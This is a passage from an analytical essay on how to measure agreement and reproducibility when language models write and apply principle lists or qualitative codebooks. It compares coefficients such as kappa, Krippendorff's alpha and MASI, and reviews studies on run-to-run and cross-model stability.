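| Each applies it to 10, with 1 in common (as by lottery) | 82% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Each applies it to 10, with none in common | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The last row shows the drawback of the alternatives. Coders who never apply the principle to the same pair still get an AC1 of 0.76, the same as coders in the first row who agree on 44 of the pairs they pick. This is the lowest possible AC1 when each coder picks 10 pairs out of 100. Menzner and Leidner stress that these coefficients measure different things, and that researchers should choose one before seeing which gives the best result.

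The measures can differ just as widely in published work. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), annotators answered a set of questions about each of 94 research papers. They agreed 88.8 percent of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, while PABAK was 0.775, mean kappa was 0.541 and alpha was 0.269. Kappa is averaged over four pairs of annotators and alpha covers all annotators together, which may explain part of the difference between those two. On whose values a paper refers to, agreement was 86.8 percent and alpha was 0.000. Most papers named no particular group, so annotators were nearly guaranteed to give matching answers. Smart and colleagues describe overall agreement as high, at around 85 percent, but the 15 questions in their table average about 70 percent.

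A sensible response is to report several figures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, gives raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because some of its labels are almost always "no". Separating agreement on "yes" from agreement on "no" also makes the problem clearer than any single coefficient does. In the principle example, the coders made 20 "yes" decisions between them and 8 had a match, so positive agreement is 40 percent, while negative agreement is 93 percent.

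### When an item can have several codes

A coder may attach several codes to one passage, and several principles may apply to one preference pair, so the comparison is then between two sets. Suppose the codes for the rusty pan answers are A for numbered steps, B for exact settings and C for a friendly tone. One coder assigns {A, B} and another assigns {A, B, C}. A coefficient that treats each set as a single category would count this as complete disagreement.

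Jaccard similarity is the number of codes that both coders assigned divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. Here it is 2/3. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, discusses a distance that multiplies Jaccard similarity by a weight for the way the sets overlap:

| Relation between the sets | Weight | Example | Jaccard | Weighted similarity | MASI distance |
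|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | {A, B} and {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One contains the other | 2/3 | {A, B} and {A, B, C} | 2/3 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Partial overlap | 1/3 | {A, B} and {B, C} | 1/3 | 1/9 | 8/9 |
| Nothing in common | 0 | {A} and {B} | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weights make sense if a missing code is less serious than a conflicting one. With {A, B} and {A, B, C}, the second coder may have been more thorough, whereas with {A, B} and {B, C}, each coder assigned a code that the other left out. The exact weights are a choice, though, and a distance of 5/9 is rather harsh for coders who differ on one friendly remark.

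Liu and colleagues measured agreement on their codebook of teachers' messages with plain Jaccard similarity. Three trained people coded the same 289 messages, and their mean pairwise similarity was 0.52 on individual items. Liu and colleagues avoided Krippendorff's alpha because, they argue, it treats partial overlap as full disagreement. That is true of alpha with its simplest distance, but alpha accepts other distances. With the MASI distance, it would have given partial credit and corrected for chance. A mean of 0.52 is hard to interpret without the full distribution. Two coders could get about that score by sharing half of their combined codes on every message, or by matching perfectly on half the messages and having nothing in common on the rest.

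Raw similarity can be high by chance. In one of Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators assigned each label to 80 percent of items at random, and their average MASI similarity was still 0.79.

Items with no codes also need a rule, because Jaccard similarity is undefined when both sets are empty. Tamme and colleagues give two empty sets a distance of zero, which counts them as perfect agreement. If the example with 100 pairs used this rule and the principle were the only code, average similarity would be 88 percent. Leaving out the 84 pairs with two empty sets would reduce it to 25 percent. Alpha with MASI distance largely avoids this inflation because empty sets also reduce the disagreement expected by chance.

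Researchers can also compare coders' decisions one code at a time and count a match whenever coders agree that a code is absent. Adding codes that nobody uses then inflates agreement. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Observers may disagree about which animal they see, but they all agree that it isn't a horse. In their worked example, three annotators label four sentences from news articles with 31 types of bias, 20 of which nobody uses. Removing the unused types lowers raw agreement from 91 to 76 percent and AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65, while a coefficient nearly identical to alpha stays at 0.23.

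Shared absences matter in some work. Menzner and Leidner give the example of an aircraft engineer with a checklist of possible defects, where most boxes should stay empty and each empty box is a finding. Whether a principle list resembles that checklist depends on how the annotator works. A model that must vote on every principle has at least been asked to consider each one. If it lists only the principles it comes up with, leaving out the others is weak evidence that it rejected them.

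### How high is high enough

Krippendorff's customary thresholds are 0.800 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Hayes and Krippendorff say the minimum depends on the research problem. In the election example, alpha was 0.76, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 95 percent chance that the true value is below 0.80, but only about a 1 percent chance that it is below 0.70. The ratings would therefore fail the 0.800 threshold but comfortably pass the 0.667 one. Hayes and Krippendorff also dismiss tests of whether agreement is better than chance, since data can easily pass such a test and still be too unreliable to use.

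The other common scale comes from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). It labels agreement poor when kappa is below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch wanted consistent terms for one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis in patients from Winnipeg and New Orleans. The neurologists' kappas work out to about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Landis and Koch call the divisions "clearly arbitrary", but other researchers can easily omit this caveat when they reuse the labels.

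The conventions also differ from each other. Landis and Koch call a coefficient of 0.70 "substantial", Krippendorff considers it good enough only for tentative conclusions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the bar for generally acceptable agreement at 0.6. The labels are even less informative when researchers apply them to coefficients they weren't designed for. The coders who never applied the principle to the same pair had an AC1 of 0.76, which would count as "substantial" agreement.

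For example, in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), one researcher and three language models coded interviews with 20 people who had tried a chatbot and a dashboard. After the codebook was clarified, alpha was 0.738, which Figliè and colleagues accepted as sufficient for exploratory work, citing Krippendorff's range for tentative conclusions. Agreement between pairs of coders ranged from 0.699, for GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, to 0.802, for the researcher and GPT 5.2. A study with only that last pair could have reported meeting the stricter threshold.

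Passonneau argues that how much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the data. That seems right for principle lists, since someone who wants a rough picture of what raters like can tolerate more disagreement than someone who plans to relabel training examples wherever a principle applies.

### Choosing a measure

For votes on a single principle, alpha is a good default because it allows several models and missing replies. Two votes for opposite answers are a worse disagreement than a vote for one answer and a vote of not applicable. Scoring the votes as +1, −1 and 0 and using squared differences makes the first kind of disagreement count four times as much as the second. It may be clearer to ask separately whether the principle applies and, when both annotators think it does, which answer it favors. The prevalence problem mostly affects the first question, because if the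 answers appear in random order, votes on the second question should divide about evenly between them. An instruction to vote even when unsure, like the one Findeis and colleagues used, probably moves disagreements from the first question to the second.

Alpha with MASI distance is a reasonable way to measure agreement on whole sets of codes, meaning all the principles that apply to a pair. Tamme and colleagues use it to compare eight models. The sets should also record which response each principle favors, so that "more specific, favors A" and "more specific, favors B" count as different codes. These measures require a shared set of codes, so two lists with no wording in common must first be matched in some way.

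Predicted choices are simpler to evaluate because the dataset contains the rater's actual choice. The percentage of correct predictions is easy to interpret as long as readers remember that guessing would get 50 percent. If each position wins half the time in both the predictions and the ratings, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. The principle about overly lengthy answers, which matched 57 percent of choices where it applied, would then have a kappa of 0.14. Kappa is uninformative, however, if the dataset always lists the preferred answer first, because observed and chance agreement are then equal and kappa is zero even for a list that predicts 99 percent of the choices.

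## Does the same model give the same list twice?

Writing a principle list involves several random steps, so a second run can produce a different list from the same ratings. Researchers can repeat all of the work or only part of it, and the more of it they repeat, the more can vary.

| What researchers repeat | What stays the same | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a finished list | Principles and pairs | Random choice of words by the model; updates to a hosted model |
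| Writing a list from the same pairs | Pairs and ratings | The above, plus random starting positions in k-means and the random draw from each group |
| Writing a list from fresh pairs | The source of the ratings | All of the above, plus which pairs the researchers happen to draw |

A language model picks each next word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely word, so in principle its output repeats exactly. Companies update the models they host, so a rerun a year later may use a different model. Findeis and colleagues name the dated versions they used, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which at least lets readers detect a change.

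The choice of prompt wording is often arbitrary, but it can change the results. Findeis and colleagues replaced their two generation prompts with a single neutral one. On an artificial dataset that rewarded false, useless and rude answers, average agreement with the ratings fell from 84 to 63 percent. The method also became much less predictable, with the standard deviation across six runs rising from 10 to 31 points.

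### Applying the same list again

A model's votes are fairly consistent when it applies the same principles twice. Clifford and colleagues found 87 percent agreement between one model's two runs on whether a principle applied and 81 percent on which answer the principle favored. If chance agreement on the favored answer is 50 percent, 81 percent corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.6. Tamme and colleagues report alphas of 0.764 to 0.917 for models reapplying their own codebooks.

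Many studies instead track how a model's agreement with human coders changes from run to run. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) reports ten runs of each combination of model and prompt, with standard deviations of kappa from 0.011 to 0.038. Kappa for the least consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranged from 0.363 to 0.468, so a researcher who ran it once could have reported either "fair" or "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. The paper calls repeated runs a minimum standard. *Introducing HALC* (2025), which presents a procedure for building coding prompts, describes a larger test in which a model coded 100 comments 50 times with each prompt. Five repetitions were enough for robust performance estimates.

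Two runs can both have a kappa of 0.42 with the human coders and still code items differently, because they make their mistakes on different items. Measuring stability therefore requires comparing the runs with each other, item by item.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, use such comparisons to find doubtful codings. Their Smart Coder framework has a model code each text several times, takes the majority code, and flags divided votes for a person to review. They tested it on 60 interviews with mathematics teachers, which GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 2 for evidence of four mathematical ideas. Two experts had agreed on the correct scores.

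Majority voting over ten runs raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.53 when the researchers had refined the instructions, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.37 when they had not. This makes sense because voting removes random errors and reinforces systematic ones. Suppose a code has two possible values and a model picks the right one in 60 percent of runs. A majority of nine runs will be right about 73 percent of the time. If the model is right in only 40 percent of runs, the majority will be right about 27 percent of the time, which is worse than a single run.

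Kappa rose most for covariance, one of the four ideas, from 0.20 to 0.49, but raw agreement rose only from 93 to 97 percent, or about two more interviews out of 60. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the divided votes were wrong, so it is unclear how well reviewers could use them to find errors.

The same procedure would work for principle lists. If a model's votes split on one pair, a person can read that pair, but if they split on many pairs for the same principle, the principle's wording probably needs work.

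### Comparing two lists that share no wording

Comparing two lists is harder than comparing two sets of votes, because researchers first have to decide which principles match. For example, one run may produce a principle about "concrete examples" and another a principle about "specific illustrations".

One option is to match the principles by meaning, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings, which is close to 1 when the texts are alike. This takes little compute, but embeddings can place opposites close together. For example, "Select the response that is more concise" and "select the response that is less concise" share a topic and nearly all their words.

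The other option is to apply both lists to the same pairs and match principles whose votes agree. In the artificial data about lemon and raspberry ice cream, one of Findeis and colleagues' runs produced a principle about "a citrus flavor option" and another produced one about "a tangy treat for refreshment". The wording differs, but both should produce votes for the lemon answer. Matching by votes would also merge "longer" and "more detailed" if longer answers in the dataset usually had more detail, although a reader would care about the difference. Noise in the votes is another limit. If a model's repeated votes on one principle agree only 81 percent of the time, even two identical principles will not match perfectly.

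After matching, researchers can measure the overlap with Jaccard similarity. Two lists of ten with six matches contain 14 distinct principles, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Some researchers instead report the share of one list that has a match in the other, which here is 60 percent.

Both figures depend on how similar two principles must be to count as a match. For example, the ten closest pairs of principles, with each principle used only once, might have similarities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.73, 0.68, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.42.

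| Similarity required | Matches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2/18 = 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 9/11 = 0.82 |

The same two lists could look almost unrelated or nearly identical, depending on the threshold for counting two principles as a match. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and it would be better to report overlap at several thresholds.

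Matching each principle only once also matters. Otherwise, if one list has three versions of "be concise" and the other has one, all three could be matched to that one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) handles a similar problem by reporting three increasingly strict measures, from the average similarity of each feature to its nearest counterpart to a count of features that pass two separate matching tests.

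Overlap also needs a chance baseline, as agreement between coders does. Models may propose stock principles about clarity and detail for almost any dataset. If every run drew ten principles at random from the same 30, two runs would share 3.3 on average, for an overlap of about 0.2. Comparing lists from unrelated datasets would give a realistic baseline.

### Six runs of Inverse Constitutional AI

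Findeis and colleagues ran most of their experiments with six random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. They report how accuracy varied but not how much the lists overlapped. With the six AlpacaEval lists, GPT-4o's accuracy on 65 test pairs ranged from 63 to 72 percent. The lists may have differed more than this range suggests, because GPT-4o averaged 73 percent with no list, and its own preferences could have kept accuracy steady whatever the lists contained.

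The paper's appendix allows a more direct check because it includes the lists with the best, median and worst accuracy in each experiment. The table compares lists of five principles, first with only identical wording counted as a match and then with paraphrases counted as matches too.

| Ratings | Lists compared | Identical wording | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Group A (30 pairs) | Best and median | 3 matches, 0.43 | 5 matches, 1.00 |
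| PRISM, Group A | Best and worst | 3 matches, 0.43 | 4 matches, 0.67 |
| PRISM, Group B (80 pairs) | Best and median | 0 matches, 0.00 | 1 match, 0.11 |
| PRISM, Group B | Best and worst | 1 match, 0.11 | 2 matches, 0.25 |
| AlpacaEval (65 pairs) | Best and median | 2 matches, 0.25 | 2 matches, 0.25 |
| AlpacaEval | Best and worst | 1 match, 0.11 | 2 matches, 0.25 |

Groups A and B are raters born in two different regions. Group A's lists are almost entirely about being concise. Group B's include principles about "freshness and deliciousness", cross-checking information and mindfulness, but each appears on only one of the three lists. Findeis and colleagues describe more detailed descriptions as a recurring theme for Group B. The best list includes "more detailed descriptions", but the median list has "more detailed steps" and the worst has "more actionable steps", so the theme recurs only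 if these different wordings are loosely counted as the same.

More data did not make Group B's lists more stable. A more likely explanation for the stability of Group A's lists is that the group's ratings had one dominant pattern, since the group preferred the same model, Mistral-7b, in all 30 pairs. If so, stability depends on the dataset as well as the method, and a method that gives stable lists on one dataset may not do so on another. Three lists chosen for their accuracy are also a small and unusual sample of possible runs.

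It is not entirely clear what varied between the AlpacaEval runs. The paper describes a new random selection of training and test pairs for each seed. Yet GPT-4o without a list scored between 71 and 74 percent in all six runs, while scores on fresh samples of 65 pairs should have a standard deviation of about five points. The runs may have used the same pairs, in which case the lists differed only because of random steps in the algorithm.

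These differences can cause a researcher to miss a bias. Principles favoring verbose or redundant answers appeared in three of the six AlpacaEval lists, and one list had a principle favoring concise answers. A researcher who ran the method once would have had about an even chance of seeing the verbosity bias. If a principle appears in half of all runs, a researcher who runs the method three times will still miss it one time in eight.

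No published study appears to have rerun principle discovery on the same preference data and reported how much the lists overlapped. The nearest evidence comes from interview research and from work on sparse autoencoders.

### Six readings of one interview

In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2025) had three models look for themes in an interview with a therapist who combines art therapy and ketamine treatment. Each model read the transcript six times at a temperature of 0.7. Themes from different runs counted as the same if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.70. Mean kappa between runs was 0.907 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.853 for GPT-4o and 0.842 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jain and colleagues call this level of agreement almost perfect.

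Their theme counts contradict this. Gemini had six consensus themes, meaning themes found in at least half of its runs. Two appeared in five of the six runs, one in four and three in three. Six runs form 15 pairs, and the two runs in a pair match on a theme if it is present in both or absent from both. They match in 10 pairs for a theme found in five runs, 7 for a theme found in four and 6 for a theme found in three. Average agreement across the six themes is therefore 50 percent.

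Including rarer themes can't raise the average above 67 percent, because at most 10 of the 15 pairs of runs can agree on a theme that appears in some runs but not others. Kappa is never higher than percentage agreement, so the 0.907 must measure something other than whether the runs found the same themes.

The counts give a rough overlap of 0.44. On average, two Gemini runs share about 2.3 of the 5.3 consensus themes that at least one of them found. Including themes below the consensus cutoff would lower the overlap. The differences between runs may not come from sampling alone, because Jain and colleagues inserted the seed number into each prompt, which made the six prompts slightly different. They also used only one transcript, so it is unclear whether another interview would give similar results.

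Their practice of printing beside each theme the number of runs it appeared in is still worth copying. "Found in three of six runs" is more informative than a kappa and would take up little space in a principle list.

### Autoencoders trained more than once

Movva and colleagues' method has a different source of randomness, the random weights from which a sparse autoencoder starts training. They trained two autoencoders with different seeds on HH-RLHF, a dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched each feature in one run to the feature with the most similar description in the other. They report that a randomly chosen feature generally has a close counterpart, and they print five examples but give no overall figure.

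This seems to be the closest anyone has come to the missing experiment, and some of the matches are loose. For example, one run had "questions the user's intentions and motives instead of addressing the request", and its counterpart was "does not directly address the request, instead asking questions or expressing confusion". Accusing the user of bad intentions is quite different from not understanding the question. Every feature also has a nearest neighbor, however distant, so the examples need similarity scores to be convincing.

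Research on autoencoders that interpret the inner workings of language models gives widely varying figures for how many features recur between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 percent of features were shared across seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000 features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93 percent match rate across five runs of an autoencoder with 15 features. Movva and colleagues use 32, so their features are probably relatively stable. However, their autoencoder keeps only the strongest few features, and Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders of this kind depend more on the seed than an older type does.

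Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same data and checked how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75 percent, but most features appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the original data. The unstable ones more often tracked surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

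Few of the unstable features reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same variation from one run to the next, so they were not just noise. Something similar could happen with principles. One run might list length and formality separately, while another lists "long and formal" and "long and casual". Few principles would match, although both lists describe the same differences between answers. Low overlap can therefore exaggerate how much two runs disagree, and it would help to check whether the lists as a whole predict the same choices.

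Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates, and built new autoencoders from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed the data nearly as well as the originals. Researchers could similarly run principle discovery several times and keep the principles that recur.

### Repetition is easy to get

Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed makes the list perfectly stable, as long as the model doesn't change. In the rusty pan example, every rerun would produce the same list, still missing "includes precise measurements."

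A fixed seed lets others check a calculation, but it doesn't show that the data determine the list. The same distinction mattered for archetypal autoencoders, which were designed to be more stable. They seemed to learn similar features in every run, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes this to the runs having started from the same initial weights, not to the design.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. In the study of psychological safety, Claude Haiku was among the most consistent models, but with the basic prompt it applied the code "expressing concerns" 37 times, while the human coders applied it 50 times. Running the model more times would have produced a similarly low count and would not have exposed the disagreement.

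A more demanding test varies everything that should not affect the list, such as the seed, the order of the pairs and minor details of the prompt, while keeping the ratings the same. Tang and colleagues did part of this by varying the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9, and got identical agreement scores each time. But they used majority votes on only five interviews, which is too few to show that temperature has no effect.

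The opposite test is to change the ratings and see whether the list changes with them. Findeis and colleagues reversed every AlpacaEval rating for a different purpose, and most of the principles changed direction. Two of the three lists printed for the original ratings favored "more practical examples", while one list from the reversed ratings favored answers that lack "specific examples or details".

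One principle barely changed, however. The best list from the original ratings had a principle favoring "consistent category naming", and the best list from the reversed ratings had one favoring "consistency in classification". If these mean the same thing, they can't both describe what the raters wanted. Chance is a plausible explanation, because a principle could qualify by applying to as few as seven of the 65 training pairs. Rerunning the method on the original ratings would not have exposed the problem. The worst of the printed lists also has a principle about consistent classification, so the repetition would have seemed to confirm the principle.

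## Do different models write and read the same principles?

Principle lists are written in ordinary English, so any competent reader should be able to use them. If a second model writes quite different principles from the same ratings, or favors different answers when applying the same principles, the list partly describes the model. Two 2026 studies measured this, one with principles and the other with interview codebooks.

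### Six models vote on the same principles

Clifford and colleagues used four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. Each model had written principles for AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, using both the original method and ICAI+, which filters and rewrites candidates. The researchers sampled ten plain and ten rewritten principles from each model, 60 of each kind in total, and had all six models vote on them using held-out pairs.

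They then compared the models two at a time, counting how often two models agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair of answers and, when both thought it did, how often the two favored the same answer. For a baseline, they had the same model vote twice.

| Who voted | Agreed on whether it applies | Agreed on which answer it favors |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two runs | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Two models, plain principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
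| Two models, rewritten principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |

(The paper's introduction gives 73.0 percent for plain principles, but the detailed results show that this figure belongs to the rewritten ones.)

The same model contradicted about a fifth of its own votes, which is surprising for calls at temperature zero. Using a different model added only about eight percentage points of disagreement to that baseline. The self-contradictions may arise because hosted models can still vary from call to call, or because a vote can change when the model reads a principle alongside different ones.

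Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, which Clifford and colleagues call the weakest of the six, favored the same answer only 66 percent of the time on plain principles, compared with 75 percent for the other pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek agreed with each other 78 to 80 percent of the time, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. The four OpenAI models agreed with each other no more often than models from different companies did, averaging 70 percent compared with 74. These figures are rough because they come from three datasets and some have margins of error above 15 points.

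Swapping one capable model for another may therefore change the votes little more than rerunning the same model. But capable models' votes may be more consistent across reruns than the 80.5 percent baseline, in which case the difference between swapping and rerunning would be larger than it looks.

### Correcting for chance

These percentages don't correct for chance agreement. If each model favors the first answer half the time, which is reasonable to assume because the researchers also swapped the order of the answers, two models voting at random would agree on 50 percent of votes. Agreement of 72.2 percent then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, and the same-model figure of 80.5 percent to about 0.61. Dividing 0.44 by 0.61 gives 0.73, a rough estimate of how well two models would agree if neither had run-to-run noise. This is well below 1, so the models do seem to read some principles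 differently.

Agreement on whether a principle applies is harder to correct for chance, because the result depends heavily on coverage, the share of pairs to which a model applies the principle. If both models have coverage c, chance agreement is c² + (1 − c)².

| Principles | Assumed coverage | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 0.04 |
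| Plain | 17% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 0.39 |
| Plain | 25% | 82.8% | 62.5% | 0.54 |
| Rewritten | 50% | 80.9% | 50.0% | 0.62 |

At 10 percent coverage, two models would therefore agree hardly more often than if each picked its pairs at random. The 17 and 50 percent figures are the average coverage of the principles that Clifford and colleagues selected for their final lists, so the coverage of the sampled principles may have been somewhat different.

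Models seem to agree considerably more on rewritten principles than on the originals once chance agreement is taken into account. Rewritten principles apply about three times as often, which makes agreement by chance much less likely. The raw percentages, however, support Clifford and colleagues' conclusion that rewriting did not significantly improve agreement between models and slightly reduced agreement on whether principles apply.

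Suppose two models each apply a plain principle to 17 of 100 pairs, and they agree on whether it applies in 82.8 percent of cases. Both then apply it to only about 8 of the same pairs, and they favor the same answer on 6 of those. At least one model applies the principle to about 26 pairs, so the two favor the same answer on roughly a quarter of those 26. For a rewritten principle that each model applies to 50 pairs, the same calculation gives about half.

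Both kappas are probably too high, because coverage varies widely within each group and many plain principles apply to almost no pairs. Some of the measured agreement comes only from models applying "more detailed" to many pairs and "more specific hashtags" to few. Calculating chance agreement separately for each principle, using the spread of coverage in the paper's results, lowers kappa to around zero for plain principles and 0.3 for rewritten ones.

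### Two lists with the same score

For the writing side, Clifford and colleagues offer one example. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini each wrote plain principles for PRISM, and the same selection procedure picked 30 from each. When the models used these lists to predict 400 held-out ratings, DeepSeek got 65.7 percent right and GPT-4o-mini got 66.0 percent, a difference of about one rating. These are four of the first ten principles from each list:

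| DeepSeek v3.1 Chat | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|
| "expresses understanding of the user's concern" | "invites further elaboration on topics" |
| "focuses on interpersonal relationships context" | "provides more detailed cleaning steps" |
| "fully embodies the character's traits" | "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures" |
| "includes personal fulfillment as a goal" | "includes practical cashflow management advice" |

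A reader of DeepSeek's list might conclude that PRISM's raters wanted warmth and good storytelling. GPT-4o-mini's list suggests they wanted practical advice. Each list includes a principle that favors more detail, but no principle appears in both.

Clifford and colleagues chose this pair because the scores matched, so it shows that two very different lists can predict equally well, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the choice of model caused the difference, because lists can differ even when the method and models are the same. When Findeis and colleagues ran their method on one group of PRISM raters, two of the printed lists shared no wording and only one paraphrase. Several principles in Clifford and colleagues' lists, such as the one about recipe failures, are so narrow that each probably came from a single conversation, and a different random draw would have replaced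 them.

Researchers would have to run each model several times on the same ratings to separate the effect of the model from chance. If two DeepSeek lists overlapped no more than a DeepSeek list and a GPT-4o-mini list did, the choice of model would not explain the differences between lists.

### An audit of 48 codebooks

Tamme and colleagues used interviews for a larger comparison of eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. AI interviewers had questioned people at one organization about six themes, including AI training and employee engagement. Each of the procedure's eight steps would work for principle lists with small changes.

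| Step | In the interview study | For a principle list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the material | Reduce 1,542 transcripts to 668 usable interviews and split them once into 13,166 units | Fix the preference pairs and the order of the answers |
| 2. Match the inputs | Give every model the same 15 interviews per theme and the same prompt | Give every model the same sample of rated pairs |
| 3. Write the codebooks | Have each model write one codebook per theme, 48 in all | Have each model write a list |
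| 4. Choose a shared codebook | Name Claude Opus 4.8 in advance as its author | Name the author of a shared list in advance |
| 5. Code repeatedly | Have each model apply its own and the shared codebook three times | Have each model vote on its own and the shared list several times |
| 6. Compare structure and agreement | Measure codebook size, coverage and alpha | Measure list length, coverage and agreement on votes |
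| 7. Measure how evenly coders use the codes | Count how assignments fall across the shared codes | Count how votes fall across the shared principles |
| 8. Interpret the differences | List disagreements for people to review | Check whether they change the conclusions about raters |

Each model uses two codebooks, its own and a shared one. Its own codebook gives the result a researcher would get by using that model from start to finish. But if GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek each use their own, the researcher can't tell whether their results differ because of the categories or because of how the models applied them. The shared codebook keeps the categories the same.

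Each of the eight models applied two codebooks, its own and a shared one. The shared codebook is Opus's own, so there were 15 distinct combinations of model and codebook instead of 16. With six themes and three runs per theme, this took 270 coding runs. Having every model apply all eight codebooks would have taken 1,152.

| Model | Codes per codebook | Units coded | Alpha, own codebook | Alpha, shared codebook |
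|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The alphas in the table compare three runs of the same model. The coverage figures are for each model's own codebooks.

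Every model had the same instruction to cover the sample with as few well-separated codes as possible, but the average number of codes per codebook ranged from 15 to 25 across models. Codebooks with more codes did not reliably cover more of the sample. DeepSeek's had the most codes but covered a smaller share of the units than Opus's or Sonnet's.

These differences affect what a researcher can report. In interviews about teamwork, Opus had separate codes for working hours, the causes of heavy workloads, time to recover, stress, and whether the workload was sustainable. GPT-4.1 had three codes, for workload intensity, how people set priorities, and constant switching between tasks. A study using GPT-4.1 might omit recovery time, and one using Opus might omit task switching.

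The models also differed in what they treated as measurable on a scale. For employee engagement, Haiku gave ordered levels, such as low to high, to 15 of its 16 codes, while DeepSeek gave them to none of its 27. A researcher using Haiku's codes would report levels of satisfaction, but one using DeepSeek's would report only whether people mentioned it.

With the shared codebook, alpha between models averaged about 0.69 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.72 across themes. Each model's agreement with itself averaged 0.84. Two of the six themes fell just short of Krippendorff's 0.667 threshold for tentative conclusions, and none came close to 0.800. Agreement between models was this low even though every code had a definition, rules for when to use it and an example. Definitions may still help, since the bare principles in Clifford and colleagues' experiment had a kappa of only about 0.44, but the two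 studies differ in too many ways to tell. A fair test would have models apply the same principles with and without definitions.

Models were not noticeably more consistent when using their own codebooks. Five of the seven models other than Opus were slightly more consistent with the shared one. The four Anthropic models agreed with each other a little more than the other four did (0.71 compared with 0.68), but an Anthropic model had written the shared codebook.

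For the seventh step, Tamme and colleagues convert the distribution of codes into an effective number of codes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here p_c is the share of all assignments that went to code c. If coders used 20 codes equally often, the effective number would be 20, and it would fall toward 1 as more of the assignments went to a single code. In the study, it ranged from 15.4 to 22.6 for codebooks in which coders used 19 to 27 codes, so no code dominated. For a principle list, a low number would mean that one or two broad principles received most of the votes.

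Differences in settings may account for some of the disagreement between models. Several models ran at temperature 1, while the Anthropic models used default sampling, and some models did more hidden reasoning than others. In a small check on 60 units, reducing Gemini's reasoning raised its agreement with itself from 0.76 to 0.82. This increase of 0.06 is more than a third of the gap between same-model and between-model agreement. The study also treated units that a model accidentally skipped as having no codes, and counted two such blanks for the same unit as agreement.

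Tamme and colleagues stress two larger limits. Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so they can't separate differences between models from random variation in writing. This is a bigger problem for the workload example than for average size. Each average covers six codebooks, but a second codebook from GPT-4.1 might have had a code for recovery time. They also had no human analysis for comparison, so they can't say which codebook was best, or whether a code that only one model wrote was an insight or a mistake.

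### Nine models and one reference list

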